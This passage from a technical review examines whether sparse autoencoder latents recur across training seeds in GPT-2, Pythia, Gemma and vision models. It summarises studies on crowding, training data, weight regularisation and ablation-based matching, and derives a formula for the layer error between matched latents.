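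A second sweep compared SAEs for the trained GPT-2 with SAEs for a copy with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, many latents from the trained model were stable, but most from the random model were not. Recurrence across seeds is a useful additional test because, as the previous section described, interpretability scores don't reliably distinguish the two models.

Recurring, or stable, latents also tend to be more important to the model. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable latents. Unstable latents were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Longer training reduced the number of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10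 billion tokens.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent in one SAE can lack a match in a second SAE even though the second represents the same information. Suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second SAE spans the same space with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular unit vectors. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.67 or −0.33, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7, but all of them do at 0.65.

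Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the directions along which one SAE's unstable decoder vectors vary most also fit the unstable vectors of other SAEs well. The unstable vectors occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59 to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable vectors.

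They then reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although further tests showed that the SAEs had partly recovered the plane itself. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

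For retrieval, this suggests using the subspace instead of a single latent. The length of an activation's projection onto the subspace, introduced earlier for features such as days of the week, is the same for any set of vectors that spans it. In the three-dimensional example, both SAEs would therefore retrieve the same samples. But the whole unstable subspace in GPT-2 is much too large for this. Its effective rank is about 450 to 500 out of 768, so a random activation's projection onto it would have nearly 80% of the activation's length. The researcher would first have to find a small group of latents that belong together.

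### Crowding, training data and regularisation

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, with 64 active latents per token, about 64% of latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7 in both other SAEs.

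The best single predictor was crowding, the mean cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active. Combining crowding with five other statistics raised the AUROC to 0.869.

Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could divide up a crowded region differently. One explanation is that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many latents.

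Lim and colleagues tested whether latents in crowded regions match better only because they have more candidates, so that some latent passes the threshold even if it isn't the right one. They first compared activations. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. The correlations were highest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal crowding but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then passed the 0.7 threshold, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the best matches.

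This is good evidence that most matches in these language models are active on the same tokens. However, all runs saw the data in the same order, which probably makes their latents more alike. The result also depends on how many latents are active per token. With 256, only 3.4% of latents were stable, or about 16% after excluding those that were almost never active. To check whether 0.7 was too strict in that case, Lim and colleagues derived a separate threshold from the similarities of random latents. This raised the share of matched latents from 1–4% to 13–15%, still far below the 66–84% for SAEs with fewer active latents.

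The amount of training data affects matching more than it affects reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Also both cosines above 0.7 |
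|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After 5 million tokens, two thirds of the latents had an identifiable counterpart, but very few had converged to that counterpart's direction. At that stage, a threshold of 0.7 mostly measures how far training has progressed. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE.

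Some of this agreement may come from shared starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 latents, that would be very unlikely. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which their developers say all started from the same seed. High similarity between such SAEs isn't evidence that latents would recur with a new seed.

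Another approach is to change the training so that more latents recur. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the squared size of the weights when training TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. In one SAE with 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of these are shared, that is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare it with a small SAE trained without it.

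Their baseline was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% stable in the same layer of the same model. The two setups differed in dictionary size and other aspects of training, so the penalty might help less in a setup that is already stable.

### Similar directions can select different samples

A latent's decoder vector doesn't affect which samples the latent is active on, so two latents can have identical decoder vectors and be active on entirely different samples. Bricken and colleagues compared latents by their activations. Bussmann and Leask switched to the cosine similarity of decoder vectors because it agreed well with activation similarity for similar latents and takes much less compute.

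Two decoder vectors that pass the matching threshold can also retrieve different samples when researchers select samples by cosine with those vectors. In the invented corpus above, samples with the feature have a mean cosine of 0.25 with its direction, and a threshold of 0.15 retrieves 89% of them. A second direction with a cosine of 0.7 to the first has a mean cosine of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 with the same samples. If the part of the second direction orthogonal to the first adds only background noise, the 0.15 threshold retrieves about 65% of them. If that part represents another feature, the threshold also retrieves samples with that feature.

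The most direct test of matched latents so far comes from vision models, not language models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings and matched their latents one to one by decoder vector. He then removed a latent's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the output changed. He did the same with the latent's match and compared the two changes.

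A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first one:

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

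No pair passed in these settings unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. The convention therefore worked well for rejecting pairs, but it accepted many whose effects differed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

To show that comparing decoder vectors alone can be misleading, Li copied the SAEs, keeping every decoder vector in place but moving the encoder vectors and biases to other latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in each setting passed.

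Li also tried replacing each latent with a combination of latents from the second SAE, in case that SAE had split the feature. In each setting, hundreds or thousands of pairs had a cosine of 0.7 or less, and even a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents reproduced the effect for at most 11 of them. At least in these vision models, then, the decoder vectors must share a subspace and the second SAE's latents must also be active on the right inputs with the right strengths.

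### How similar a pair has to be

The difference between two latents at the layer itself has a simple formula. Let $z$ and $z'$ be their strengths on a token and $d$ and $d'$ their unit decoder vectors, so that they contribute $z\,d$ and $z'd'$ to the reconstruction. Summing over all tokens, Li defines the layer error as

$$E = \frac{\sum \|z'd' - z\,d\|^2}{\sum \|z\,d\|^2} = \frac{\sum z'^2 + \sum z^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum z z'}{\sum z^2}$$

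Three quantities determine the result: the cosine of the decoder vectors $c = d \cdot d'$, the cosine of the activation patterns $\rho$, and the ratio of overall strengths $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum z z'}{\sqrt{\sum z^2}\,\sqrt{\sum z'^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{\sum z'^2}}{\sqrt{\sum z^2}}$$

Substituting them gives

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For fixed $c$ and $\rho$, the derivative of the error with respect to $r$ is $2r - 2c\rho$, so the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires $c\rho \geq \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$, however strong the two latents are. If they are equally strong overall ($r = 1$), then $c\rho$ must be at least 0.875.

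| $c$ | $\rho$ | Error at equal strength | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if its activation patterns are identical. If the patterns have a cosine of 0.9, the decoder vectors need a cosine of at least 0.96 to pass. Li fitted a rule to predict from cosines alone which pairs would pass, and it also required 0.96 for the decoder vectors, along with 0.71 for the encoder vectors.

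This standard is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants a list of samples. Two latents with $c = 0.7$ and $\rho = 1$ are active on exactly the same tokens, so they retrieve the same samples, even though removing them would affect the model differently. But a decoder threshold would accept two latents with $c = 1$ and a low $\rho$, even though their lists differ.

### Checks to add to a cosine match

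To measure how much the retrieved samples overlap, the researcher runs both latents on the same held-out corpus, with the thresholds she uses in practice, and divides the number of samples that both retrieve by the number that at least one retrieves. Similar activation patterns don't guarantee a high overlap. Suppose one latent has a strength of 10 on 100 samples and is otherwise inactive. Its match has the same strength on those samples and a strength of 1 on 300 others. Then $\rho$ is 0.985, but the sets overlap by only 25%, because the second latent retrieves four times as many samples. Raising the second latent's threshold to just above 1 makes the two sets identical, so the researcher should compare overlap at several thresholds before rejecting the match.

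**Agreement in strength.** In the same example, with identical decoder vectors, the layer error is only 0.03 because the 300 additional activations are weak. The error depends mostly on the strongest activations, so it can be small even when the latents disagree near the threshold. It therefore helps to report $\rho$ and $r$ separately and to recalculate $\rho$ for samples near the threshold. If $r$ is far from 1, the two latents need different strength thresholds even if they rank the samples in the same order.

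To test whether two latents do the same thing in the model, researchers should remove each one separately and compare the changes in the output. Screening pairs by layer error first saves time. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li needed 0.01 seconds per pair for the layer error and about 1.1 seconds for the full test, and predictions from the layer error were wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of these mistakes persisted on new images, where the pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45. The later layers had amplified a small difference, and only the full test could detect that amplification.
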